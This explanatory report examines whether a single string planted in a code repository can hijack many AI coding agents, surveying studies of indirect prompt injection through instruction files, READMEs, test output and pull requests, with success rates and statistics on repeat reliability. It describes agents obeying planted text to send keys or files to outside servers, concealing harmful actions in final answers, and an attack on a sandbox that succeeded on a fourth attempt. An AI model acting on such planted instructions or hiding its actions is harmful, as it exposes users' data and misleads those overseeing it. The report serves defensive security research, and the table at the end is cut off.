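# Can one malicious string in a code repository hijack many AI coding agents, and agents from different vendors?

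## How a planted string reaches a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Developers use coding agents to install projects, fix bugs, write features and review changes that other people propose. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google, GitHub Copilot and the editor Cursor. An agent works inside a repository, the collection of code, documentation and settings for a software project, and much of what it reads there comes from people its user has never met. A planted string is text that somebody places in a repository, or in the output of its code, to make an agent act against its user's wishes. Every developer whose agent opens that repository is exposed to the same text, so one string might cause many failures at once.

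### What the software adds to the model

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) divides a coding agent into a model, a set of tools, and a harness that runs the loop between them. On each turn, the model receives the context, which is the whole transcript so far, and produces a proposal, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a shell command. The harness executes the proposal and appends the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and makes another proposal, and the loop repeats until the task is done. Because the model can only produce text, the harness is what accesses the disk and the network, by default with the user's privileges.

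"Agent software" means the harness together with the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), the tools, the permission rules, and often a sandbox, which is an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach. Two agents may run the same model and differ in all of these. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, task and context. A popular agent has many instances running at any moment.

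### Why the model has no firm boundary

An agent's context contains the vendor's instructions, the user's request, the contents of any file the agent has opened and the output of any command it has run. These have very different levels of authority, but they all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. This makes possible an attack that *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instruction reaches the model through material it retrieves rather than through its user. The attacker only has to leave the instruction where the application will later look.

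Most of Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations concerned Bing Chat, but one was an early version of the attack considered here. They placed an instruction in a comment inside a code package, and when a developer opened the package, a code-completion tool drew the comment into its context. The injection worked, but they found it very sensitive to the surrounding context and much weaker inside larger applications. So even in 2023 there was reason to doubt that a string that works in a small demonstration would work across many different contexts.

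Model developers have since tried to create the missing boundary through training. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a scheme in which a model learns to rank system prompts above user instructions, and user instructions above anything from tools or outside content. This reduces the number of successful attacks but can't rule them out, because the defence still depends on what Bouras and colleagues call a probabilistic decision about whether a passage is an instruction. A planted string therefore has some probability of success, which is hard to estimate from a single demonstration.

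Repositories are also full of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, such as which package to install first or which command runs the tests. An agent that ignored them all would be useless, so it has to judge whether each command serves the user. Better training may not remove this difficulty. The benchmark in *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) exploits it, using 500 real README files (a README is a project's introductory page). Hostile instructions were inserted by hand into the requirements or setup section, where a reader expects to find commands to run, so they appear among legitimate commands written in the same style.

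### Where a string can sit

The places where a string can be planted differ mainly in whether the software adds the text to the model's context automatically or the model has to open it.

| Place | How the text enters the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | The software loads them automatically | Maintainers and contributors; in automated review, also the author of a change that nobody has accepted yet |
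| README and other documentation | The model opens them if the task leads there | Maintainers and contributors |
| Build and package configuration | The model opens it mostly when installing or building | Maintainers and contributors |
| Comments in source code | The model opens the source file around them | Maintainers, contributors, authors of copied code |
| Test files | The model opens them when it inspects or repairs tests | Maintainers and contributors |
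| Printed output | The software returns it to the model after a command runs | Whoever wrote the code that ran, dependencies included |
| Issues and pull requests | Triage and review software passes them to the model | On a public project, usually anyone with an account |

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md exist to steer agents. The AGENTS.md website describes the format as a README for agents and reports that over 60,000 open-source projects use it. An AGENTS.md file typically covers where the relevant code is, which commands to run and what must be true before a change counts as finished. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, notes that the official guidance requires no particular sections or fixed schema; the file is ordinary Markdown. Nothing in the format therefore lets software distinguish a hostile line from a build instruction.

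The agent's software also gives these files unusual weight. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) studied agents that review pull requests (proposed changes to a project) without human involvement. They found that Codex walks the directory tree and loads AGENTS.md, Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, and Anthropic's review tool directs the model to follow CLAUDE.md. All three do this before the model sees the proposed change. The model receives a string in such a file as guidance from the project's owner. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) gives CLAUDE.md as the file for Claude Code and AGENTS.md as the one for other agents, so a string in only one of them may never load automatically in another vendor's agent, even if that agent's model is susceptible.

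A README is not specific to one vendor's agent, but the model reads it only on demand. The same is true of comments, configuration and tests, and whether an agent reads them depends a good deal on what the user asks for. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents opened a poisoned file when the task pointed towards it. Agents read the build configuration in 86.4% of runs that asked them to set up a project, and the test file in 72.3% of runs that asked them to run the tests. The study planted malicious code rather than persuasive text, a difference discussed below, but the reading rates are relevant to both. Even when the task pointed towards the file, agents never opened it in a fair share of runs.

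Whatever a command prints goes back into the context, so the model can receive a planted string without opening the file that holds it. Bouras and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent only to fix failing tests. A tampered test prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, and an agent that believes the notice writes the attacker's key into the source code. The printed text can also come from outside the repository, through a dependency (a package by other people that the project's code uses), as happened with the Java testing library jqwik.

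Human readers often have no chance to notice a planted string. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) explain that GitHub, the largest host of public repositories, never displays HTML comments on the rendered page, but an agent that receives the raw file gets them in full.

### How the string gets into the repository

The simplest route is through a hostile maintainer, who owns the project and can write anything in it. Zhu and colleagues point out that such a maintainer can buy fake GitHub stars to make the project look popular. Attacks of this sort seem rare so far. Nakibly and Babo searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories and found four with hidden text that attacked visitors' agents. The four consisted of two attacks and a renamed copy of each. The search covered only text that GitHub hides from human readers, so it would have missed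 hostile instructions in plain view.

A stolen account is more worrying, because it lets an attacker alter a project that people already trust. Zhu and colleagues cite the compromise of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, as an example, although those attackers shipped a remote-access program rather than text for a model. The third route is an ordinary contribution, in which an outsider proposes a useful change that also contains the string, and a maintainer accepts it. Developers can also add a string themselves when they copy rule files, the instruction files of editors such as Cursor, from public collections. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) took its test files from one such collection with more than 33,000 stars.

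With automated review, a planted string can reach an agent before anyone accepts the proposed change. The review software fetches the change, and if it adds an instruction file, the agent may load that file as guidance for reviewing the same change. Isbarov and colleagues confirmed this on live, disposable repositories. The exposed setup is common. Their search of GitHub in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's review tool, 2,200 for OpenAI's and 1,600 for Google's, though not all of these will run on a stranger's contribution without approval.

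### Persuasion, malicious code and software flaws

Reports of "hijacked coding agents" cover three different events, and only one of them is the subject here.

The attack that matters here relies on the model following planted text as an instruction. Liu and colleagues put an instruction in a Cursor rule file, presented as a debugging step, to send any keys found in the code to an outside server. The agent announced that it would search for the keys and send them, then tried to do so. Nothing in the file was executable, so the attack depended entirely on the model acting on the text.

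Malicious code can succeed without the model being persuaded of anything or even seeing the file. If a poisoned test file contains a program that steals a password, an agent that runs the tests also runs that program, just as a human developer would by typing the same command. The model still has some influence, since it may spot the code and refuse. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, when the task was to run the tests, the attack succeeded in 44.7% of runs overall and in 51.3% of the runs where the agent had read the file. Agents read the file in 72.3% of runs, so those runs account for about 37 of the 44.7 percentage points. The rest, roughly one success in six, came from runs in which the agent had not read the poisoned file.

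An attacker can exploit flaws in agent software without the model making any decision. Liu and colleagues cite catalogued vulnerabilities in Claude Code and Copilot that let an attacker's commands run before the user is asked whether to trust the project. Such a flaw is specific to a product and version, and replacing the model would not fix it.

Some incidents combine persuasion with a design error. According to Maloyan and Namiot, in a Copilot vulnerability that Microsoft patched in August 2025, planted text first got the model to edit a settings file. The new setting switched off confirmation for every later command.

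The three kinds of attack would spread among agents in different ways. Malicious code can harm anyone who runs it on a suitable machine, whichever vendor supplied the model. A software flaw can affect every unpatched copy of one product without affecting its competitors. Persuasion depends on how the model responds to a particular text in a particular context, and that response can vary from run to run. A success rate for poisoned test code is therefore poor evidence of how well a persuasive string works across vendors, and any such figure needs to be labeled with the kind of attack it measures.

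### Four links between the string and the harm

For a persuasive string to do damage, an agent must open the repository, the string must enter the model's context, the model must comply, and the software must let the resulting action through. The probability of a hijack is the product of the four, each taken on condition that the earlier ones have happened:

P(hijack) = P(opens) × P(enters | opens) × P(complies | enters) × P(allowed | complies)

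An agent usually encounters a repository because the user chose that project, though some workflows start the agent automatically. Whether the planted string then reaches the model depends on where the string is, what the task is, and how the software around the model, called the harness, loads text. Whether the model obeys the string depends on the model, but also on how much authority the harness gives the text. Isbarov and colleagues make a similar distinction, classing the refusal of an instruction in a pull request as model behaviour and the loading of a file as authoritative as harness behaviour.

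The last step, where the agent's proposed action is either carried out or blocked, gets the least attention, but it can stop an attack that has succeeded at every earlier step. Permission prompts, sandboxes and network limits all act after the model has started following the planted instructions. In one of the attacks that Isbarov and colleagues developed to steal an access token, the sandbox and network rules blocked three simpler attempts before a fourth worked. Bouras and colleagues propose a defence that operates entirely at this step. Their system lists the permitted actions before the agent reads any file contents, then checks every proposed action against that list. A sub-agent permitted only to run tests therefore cannot rewrite source code, even if the test output leads it to try.

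Published success rates cover different parts of this chain, so interpreting one requires knowing which runs are in its denominator. Liu and colleagues turned on automatic command execution, and Zhu and colleagues let their agents act without approval, so the fourth link was little obstacle in either study. Their results are fair for developers who work this way but overstate the risk for those who read each command before allowing it. A test that pastes the string straight into the context also assumes that the first two links succeed.

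Two questions remain once the chain is in place. The first is how reliably a string that hijacks one instance of a model hijacks other instances of that model. The second is whether the same string, unchanged, also works on other vendors' models and agents. The cleanest test of reliability repeats one string on one model with everything else held fixed. Later tests can vary the user's task and the string's position, as they would vary among real users. Answering the second question requires replaying the string on other companies' models, then running the same repository through complete agents, each with its own loading rules and permissions. Real incidents provide a check on the laboratory results, and estimating how many agents would fail at the same time requires both.

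## Repeating one string on one model

To measure how reliably a planted string works, a tester keeps the model, the agent software, the user's task, the repository and the exact wording of the string the same across fresh runs that share no memory. The string's repeat reliability is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. A string with 90% repeat reliability in a popular repository would hijack most of the instances that read it. Even at 2%, ten thousand exposed instances would produce about 200 hijacks, although any one user would probably not be affected.

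A tester who records a model's name but not its settings may be averaging over several different systems. Many models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write out some reasoning before they act, and vendors may add filters around the model. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which reports test results, an automated attacker succeeded against an older model, Opus 4.8, in 7.03% of attempts on coding scenarios with thinking on and 17.44% with it off. With thinking off, adding probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, cut the success rate to 4.11%.

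Studies of poisoned repositories often don't repeat one string on one model because runs are expensive. Zhu and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of task, prompt style and rules, but they chose to spread those trials across 20 repositories and two ways of planting the code rather than repeat the same case. A 50% success rate in such a design could mean that every case works half the time, or that half the cases always work and the rest never do.

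### Why identical copies behave differently

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two instances with the same context can therefore write different words, and everything after the first difference may diverge. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that an agent given the same task twice may produce two different results. A coding agent makes many such random choices over a long task, and an instance that searches the repository with a slightly different command may never open the file that holds the string.

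The context is also rarely identical between runs, because the transcript can include the date, the user's name, the folder path, the operating system and the timings printed by a test run. A tester can keep most of these fixed, but they will vary across real users' machines.

The provider's servers add some variation. They process many requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, even with random sampling switched off. Providers also change models, system prompts and filters without changing the product name. Such a change affects many instances at once, so a string that worked in nine runs out of ten last week might fail everywhere today.

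### What happened when Gray Swan replayed successful strings

The most useful evidence on whether a string works repeatedly on the same model comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants tried to hijack 13 models through indirect prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected 2,679 successful strings and ran them again, including on the models they had originally hijacked. The results form a matrix with source models in the rows and target models in the columns. The diagonal cells show how often strings succeeded again on their original model (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

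Many strings failed when rerun on the same model. For the Claude and GPT families, reruns succeeded at least 50% of the time, a rate Dziemian and colleagues describe as on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL 235B. They give no minimum rate for the other five models.

That parity is surprising because the models differed greatly in how hard they were to break. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt against Opus had been equally likely to succeed, replaying the successful ones would also have worked about 0.5% of the time. The actual rate was at least a hundred times higher, so success depended heavily on the particular string and scenario, and much less on randomness in the model's output. Working strings were harder to find for Opus, but they worked again about as often as strings that had broken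 weaker models.

The estimate for Opus is based on only 44 strings. If half of them had succeeded again, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 64%. The estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are somewhat more precise because they are based on 163 and 150 strings, respectively.

A larger problem is that the researchers ran each string only once per model in the replay, which they acknowledge may give unreliable results. A 50% average could mean that every string works half the time, so any string hijacks about half of the instances it reaches. It could equally mean that half the strings work every time and the other half were flukes, so an attacker with a good string hijacks every instance it reaches. Only repeated runs of individual strings could distinguish these two cases.

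The rerun rate probably understates how often the harmful action recurred, because in most scenarios an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the action and then concealed it in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of competition attempts, and about 53% of those runs also passed the concealment check. For Opus 4.5, about 24% of the runs with the harmful action passed that check. Some of the failed reruns may therefore be cases where the agent carried out the action and then mentioned it, which still counts as a hijack when counting simultaneous failures.

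Other features of the design push the estimate up. The organisers gave the model a prepared transcript that already contained the planted string, whereas a live agent might miss it. They also asked vendors to switch off the extra filters that some apply by default, which might have caught the string. The rerun figure covers all three settings (tool use, coding and computer use), and coding made up 15 of the 41 scenarios, so the rate for coding alone could be different.

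### Why a successful string usually does worse the second time

The rerun used only strings that had already worked. Some of those first successes were due to luck and would not all repeat, so the group's success rate was bound to fall below its original 100%.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose testers try 1,000 strings, of which 20 succeed on 90% of runs and 980 succeed on 2%. The first round produces about 18 successes from the strong strings and about 20 from the weak ones. When the testers rerun these 38 strings, about 16 of the strong ones succeed again, along with perhaps one weak one at most. The rerun success rate is roughly 44%, even though the model has not changed.

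In general, let p be a string's true success rate, and let E stand for the average over all the strings tried. If testers keep whatever works on the first run, then

expected rerun rate = E[p²] / E[p]

This is higher than the average E[p] whenever strings differ in quality, because better strings are more likely to pass the first round. But it is below 100% unless every string that passed works every time.

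Published demonstrations need the same correction. A video of a hijacked agent shows that the string worked at least once, but not how many attempts failed first. To measure the string's reliability, a tester has to choose it first and then count only new runs.

Real attacks, however, may be more reliable than the competition's average string. Participants needed only one success, but an attacker who plans to plant a string in a popular repository has good reason to test candidates privately many times and discard those that worked only by chance. In the invented example, strings that survive two rounds succeed in the third about 88% of the time. Cheap access to the target model is enough for this screening.

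### One string for many agents, or many strings for one agent

Developers usually publish the probability that at least one of an attacker's k attempts on a target succeeds, where the attacker often uses a different string each time. A planted string keeps the same wording, and k different instances encounter it. If its repeat reliability is r, the expected number of hijacks is k × r. The probability of at least one success in k attempts can be high even when only a very small share of instances is hijacked.

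CAISI staff tried each of five malicious tasks in AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents, 25 times against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after repeated attempts. CAISI describes the repeated attempts as representing an attacker who can keep trying, so the 80% presumably counts an attack as successful if any of its 25 runs succeeded. The 57% is the better guide to what share of many agent instances would be hijacked.

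The two figures also show that the attack was more likely to succeed in some cases than in others. If it had a 57% chance of success on every run of every case, the chance of a given case resisting all 25 runs would be less than one in a billion. Yet about a fifth of the cases apparently did.

Newer benchmarks show a similar pattern with varied strings. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The shortfall at a hundred suggests that some scenarios were very hard to break while others broke quickly. Opus 5 did much better on a later benchmark of 1,130 strings chosen because they worked well across models. Anthropic reports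 that attacks had a 0.2% chance of success in one attempt and 2.0% within 15.

For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The results against Opus 5 were as follows.

| Opus 5 setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking, no added safeguards | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
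| Without thinking, no added safeguards | 0.41% | 8 of 40 |
| With thinking, probes on | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Without thinking, probes on | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |

The top row amounts to about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, or 0.56%. This attacker rarely found a string that worked even once, which is good news for defenders because an attack has to exist before anyone can plant it. But the 0.56% doesn't measure how often a given string would work if repeated, so it doesn't mean that a planted string would hijack about one Opus 5 instance in 180. The table would look the same whether the strings behind those successes would work on every run or hardly ever work again, so it sets no upper limit on the reliability of the best string.

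How scarce working strings are also depends on the attacker. Anthropic calls its test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact scenario and risk detection with each attempt. But Shade had trained on earlier models before Anthropic tested it on Opus 5, so an attacker who tuned strings on Opus 5 itself might find more.

A result of zero successful attacks covers only the strings tried, and it can also go out of date quickly. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 recorded no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment. By July, Shade was breaking Opus 4.8, a later model, in 38 of 40 coding scenarios with thinking off. The most likely explanation is that the later test was harder. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 12 published defences. Most had originally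 reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a tester runs one string 40 times and sees no hijacks. If the true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^40, assuming independent runs. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence. For n runs without a success, the formula is

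upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 40, the limit is about 7.2%. A string could produce no hijacks in 40 test runs and still hijack about 720 of 10,000 exposed instances.

| Runs with no hijack | Highest rate still allowed | Expected hijacks among 10,000 instances at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 720 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 100 |
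| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

For more than about 30 runs, dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer.

Published experiments are often near the top of this table. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) used 20 trials per setting on agents that alternate between reasoning and tool calls. Claude Haiku had no hijacks in any setting, and the paper correctly gives an upper limit of 16.1% for each, which is a little higher than the table's limit because the paper uses a two-sided interval. GPT-4o-mini had 12 hijacks in 20 trials in one setting, and the same method gives a range of about 39% to 78% for the true rate. That is enough to call the attack a serious problem, but not to say whether it would hijack most instances.

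A claim that a string rarely succeeds therefore needs a number. A tester needs about 300 runs without a successful attack to claim a success rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to claim one below 0.1%. The 0.1% standard is more sensible for an agent with many thousands of users, but few researchers will meet it because each trial requires a full agent run.

Claims of reliability take fewer runs to support. If all n runs succeed, the lower limit on the true rate is 0.05^(1/n). Five successes in five runs support the claim that the string works more often than not, 29 out of 29 support a rate of at least 90%, and 59 out of 59 support at least 95%. A few failures lower the limit noticeably. With 36 successes in 40 runs, the observed rate is 90%, but the lower limit is 79%. After a single successful demonstration, the limit is only 5%, even before allowing for the selection effect.

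These limits apply to one string under the conditions of the test. If 40 different strings were tried once each and all failed, that would limit the average success rate for strings of that kind to 7.2%, so one string in 14 could still work every time. Forty runs on a single afternoon might also all use the same server version and filters, so a careful tester would spread them over several days and repeat some after each update.

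## Changing the user's task and the place of the string

A success rate from repeated runs applies to one task and one location of the string in the repository. Users of a popular project may ask their agents to install it, run its tests or fix a bug, and each job leads the agent to different files and commands. A string that hijacks nearly every instance doing one job may never reach the instances doing another.

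The rate for a whole population of users is an average of the task rates, weighted by how many users give each task:

population rate = sum over all tasks of (share of users × success rate)

The shares are usually unknown, and most experiments measure the success rate for only one task. The best evidence on how much the rate varies between tasks comes from CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built to change the user's task while keeping the attack nearly the same.

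### Running tests was five times as risky as fixing a bug

Zhu and colleagues chose 20 real repositories, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java, including the web framework React. In each they planted code that reads a system file and sends it to an outside server. A mock server inside the test container recorded whether the data arrived. They then gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, one of four tasks: install the project, run its tests, fix a real bug from the project's records, or add a feature requested there.

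They combined the four tasks with four ways of phrasing the request and three sets of extra instructions for the agent. They ran each of the 48 combinations 40 times, spread across the repositories, for a total of 1,920 runs. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each transcript by whether the agent had flagged the planted content. Its labels differed from those of human annotators in 6 of 192 transcripts.

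| Task | Attack success rate (95% interval) | Alert rate (95% interval) | Task done and no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% (41.1–50.0) | 9.4% (7.1–12.3) | 34.9% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% (21.2–28.9) | 34.9% (30.7–39.2) | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% (11.9–18.2) | 1.5% (0.7–3.0) | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% (6.4–11.5) | 1.3% (0.6–2.7) | 44.7% |

The attack succeeded 5.3 times as often when the user asked the agent to run tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug. The malicious code was in a test file in both cases, so the difference comes from the task. An agent told to run the tests tends to run the whole suite, including the poisoned file, whereas an agent fixing a bug inspects and runs code more selectively. The success rate for the setup task is harder to compare because the researchers put the malicious code in the build configuration for that task. Running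 tests was also the riskiest task for the three other agent-model pairings they tried, although by less than a percentage point in one of them.

Agents also warned users less often when running tests than when setting up a project. In one pair of runs on the JavaScript library axios, the user's phrasing was the same but the task differed. The agent setting up the project read the package configuration, noticed a suspicious installation step and warned the user before running it. The agent running the tests read the poisoned file, treated it as part of the test machinery and kept fixing and rerunning tests without mentioning it. Warnings were rarest in the bug and feature tasks, but the attack also succeeded less often in those tasks.

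The population rate can more than double depending on the mix of tasks. Suppose that 10% of a project's users run its tests, 10% set it up, 40% fix bugs and 40% add features. At these per-task hijack rates, the attack would hijack about 16% of their agent instances. If 60% run the tests, 20% set the project up, 10% fix bugs and 10% add features, it would hijack about 35%. Both mixes are invented, but the second might resemble a project whose users mostly run agents in automated test pipelines.

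### Reading the poisoned file

Zhu and colleagues also report whether the agent read the poisoned file in the runs without extra instructions. Some attacks succeeded even when it hadn't. Converting the published percentages back into counts separates these from the attacks that succeeded when the agent had read the file.

| Task | Hijacked when the agent read the file | Hijacked when it did not |
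|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 59 of 115 (51%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Set up the project | 37 of 140 (26%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |

During setup, the attack succeeded more often when the agent didn't read the file. All 50 alerts in the setup runs came from agents that had read it, so reading gave them a chance to notice the problem. During test runs, agents that read the file were hijacked more often, probably because agents that work harder on the tests read and run more files. These counts don't show whether an agent read the file before or after the code ran, and 22 runs is a small sample, so confirming the reversal would take a larger experiment.

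For a persuasive string, the right-hand column would be close to zero, so the 45.5% shouldn't serve as an estimate for planted text.

The reading rates are more useful for judging planted text. If 72.3% of agents running the tests open a particular test file, as they did in CIPR, a string in that file can't hijack more than 72.3% of them, however persuasive it is, unless the test code prints the string so that agents can see it without opening the file. An attacker could therefore reach more of the agents that run tests by using printed text, though an agent that only reads the source might never see the output.

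### How users phrase requests and what rules they add

Users word the same task differently, so Zhu and colleagues looked for realistic wordings by gathering 1,296 requests to coding agents from screenshots on the social networks X and Xiaohongshu. They kept 635, had a model score them on 12 traits such as directness and typing errors, and grouped them into 15 styles. After a pilot experiment, they chose the three styles whose results differed most from those of a plain request.

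Even these styles changed the success rate only slightly. It was 25.8% for plain requests, 26.5% for vague requests full of typos, 21.1% for vague, chatty ones and 20.5% for terse ones. After adjustment for task and extra instructions, the odds of success with terse requests were 0.71 times those with plain requests (95% interval 0.51 to 0.98). This is weak evidence of an effect, because the difference would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing three styles with the plain one.

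The paper gives two possible effects of a terse request. It could make the agent explore more and so discover the poisoned file, or it could make the agent do less work and stop before it reaches the malicious code. The results favour the second explanation. Agents with terse requests raised slightly fewer alerts than agents with plain ones, and they completed 54.7% of their tasks compared with 62.3%. In a keyboard firmware project, the agent with the plain request made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands, which reached the poisoned tests. With the terse request, it made 37 calls and ran two test commands, neither of which reached them.

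Most of the difference came from setup tasks, where terse requests cut success from about 29% to 13%. They caused no such drop in bug and feature tasks, where the agent always received the full bug report or feature request and so had plenty of detail even when the user wrote little.

Security rules did little to stop the attack. One group of agents carried ordinary skills, which are folders of reusable instructions that developers share. A second group also had security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code and a requirement to ask before making network requests. The rules raised the alert rate from 10.1% to 14.8%, but the attack's success rate fell only from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues explain that the warning often came too late to stop the code.

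The rules may help more with some tasks. In setup runs, agents with the rules raised alerts 43% of the time, compared with 31% for agents with skills alone, and attack success fell from 26% to 19%. With 160 runs in each group, even this drop in attack success could be due to chance. Someone estimating the risk to a population shouldn't assume that users who add such rules are much safer.

### Rule files that reach the model on every task

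The task should matter less when the string is in a file that the software loads automatically. Liu and colleagues tested such files in 2025 with a system called AIShellJack. It inserts hostile instructions into an editor's rule file, sends the editor a normal coding request and logs the commands the editor runs. They wrote 314 instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The techniques ranged from listing files to creating user accounts and stealing passwords.

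With automatic model selection, Cursor carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project. The widely repeated figure of 84% is Cursor's highest result. GitHub Copilot carried out 41.1% of the attacks with one of the two models tested and 52.2% with the other. All these results are for products and models from mid-2025, so they are better treated as historical than as current success rates.

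Liu and colleagues ran each attack only once, so the 84% is a rate across a collection of instructions and doesn't show how reliably any one of them works when repeated. They counted an attack as successful when the editor ran a command that matched the attacker's purpose, even if the editor didn't finish the attack. In a sample they checked by hand, about 90% of the successful attacks had carried out the full action. The success rate also varied with the attacker's goal. It was 91% for instructions to look around the system and 56% for instructions to send data out, although the second figure rests on only nine instructions tried in five projects.

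To see whether the user's request mattered, the researchers tried 20 of the attacks with five different requests. With each request, between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded. One request asked only for a new README and didn't mention the rule file, yet 18 attacks worked. The lowest result came from the request that did name the rule file, so the differences are probably noise.

This is very different from the fivefold gap between tasks in CIPR, most likely because the rule file loads automatically. It enters the context on every task, so the second link in the chain from string to harm no longer depends on the user's task. The comparison isn't controlled, because CIPR used malicious code and a different agent. But it suggests that an attacker who can write to an instruction file doesn't have to guess what the repository's users will be doing.

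Moving the string elsewhere in the same rule file made little difference, and 19 of 20 attacks succeeded. Weakening the text that framed the attacker's request cut successes to none of 20 in one version and one of 20 in another, even though Cursor still had the rule file. Automatic loading guarantees that the model receives the string, but the model may not follow it.

Newer models can receive malicious guidance and show little sign of obeying it. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, a study from Ruhr University Bochum, planted guidance in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that presented safety checks in code as bad engineering. Two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with two Chinese models, completed 36 programming tasks with and without the file. The share of secure completions changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction.

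In 30 of 204 pairs of completions, one version was secure and the other was not. The secure version was the one written without the hostile file in 15 pairs and the one written with it in the other 15. Each agent completed each task only once per condition, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but not one that made most of the code insecure. The requested behavior was also subtler than running a command, so the result doesn't show that current agents would refuse the instructions in AIShellJack.

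Alerts predicted the outcome poorly here as well. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the OpenCode models, flagged the forcefully worded file as an attack in a third of its sessions but never flagged the milder version. Across all models, agents flagged the file as an attack in 18 sessions. Compared with the same task without the file, three of those sessions lost security and two gained it.

### READMEs and the pages they link to

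An agent usually opens a README because its task calls for it. *You Told Me to Do It* reports experiments with one such task, installing software, using a computer-use agent that ran Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. An attack counted as a success only if private data arrived at an outside server, and the success rate reached 85%. The string worked about equally well near the start, middle or end of the README.

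The researchers also moved the string out of the README and into files that the agent could reach only by following links. They tried seven goals, with seven runs of each at every distance. Combining the goals gives 49 runs per distance:

| Links between the README and the string | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 of 49 (65%) |
| 1 | 37 of 49 (76%) |
| 2 | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| 3 | 27 of 49 (55%) |
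| 4 | 23 of 49 (47%) |
| 5 | 21 of 49 (43%) |

A string one or two links away from the README worked at least as often as one in the README. The researchers attribute the decline at greater distances to the agent's growing caution, though it may also have followed fewer links to the end. They suggest limiting agents to one level of links, but that would still allow attacks from the distance at which the string worked most often in their tests.

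The attacker's goal made more difference than the string's distance. Instructions to email a file worked in one or two of seven runs at every distance, while instructions to upload or copy a file mostly worked when the string was no more than two links away.

The 85% success rate also applies only when the user's task leads the agent to read the README. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of a project's users ask their agents to install it and the other users' agents never open the README. A string in the README with an 85% success rate would then hijack 8.5% of instances. If every user's agent automatically loads some other file, a string in that file would hijack 20% of instances with a success rate of only 20%.

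### Comparing loaded and referenced files in Claude Code and Codex

The closest comparison of the two kinds of file is *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Washington. The researchers built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with project notes, personal preferences and a small code library. Claude Code or Codex loaded the main instruction file at the start of each session. That file contained instructions to read several others, but the agent had to decide to open them.

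The researchers planted three kinds of hostile text and gave each agent an ordinary task in ten separate runs. Early in the project, they had tried to make agents write hostile text from outside into these files. That didn't easily work, so they planted it themselves, and the results assume that an attacker has already got the text into the file.

| What the text asked for | Where it was | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
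|---|---|---|---|---|---|
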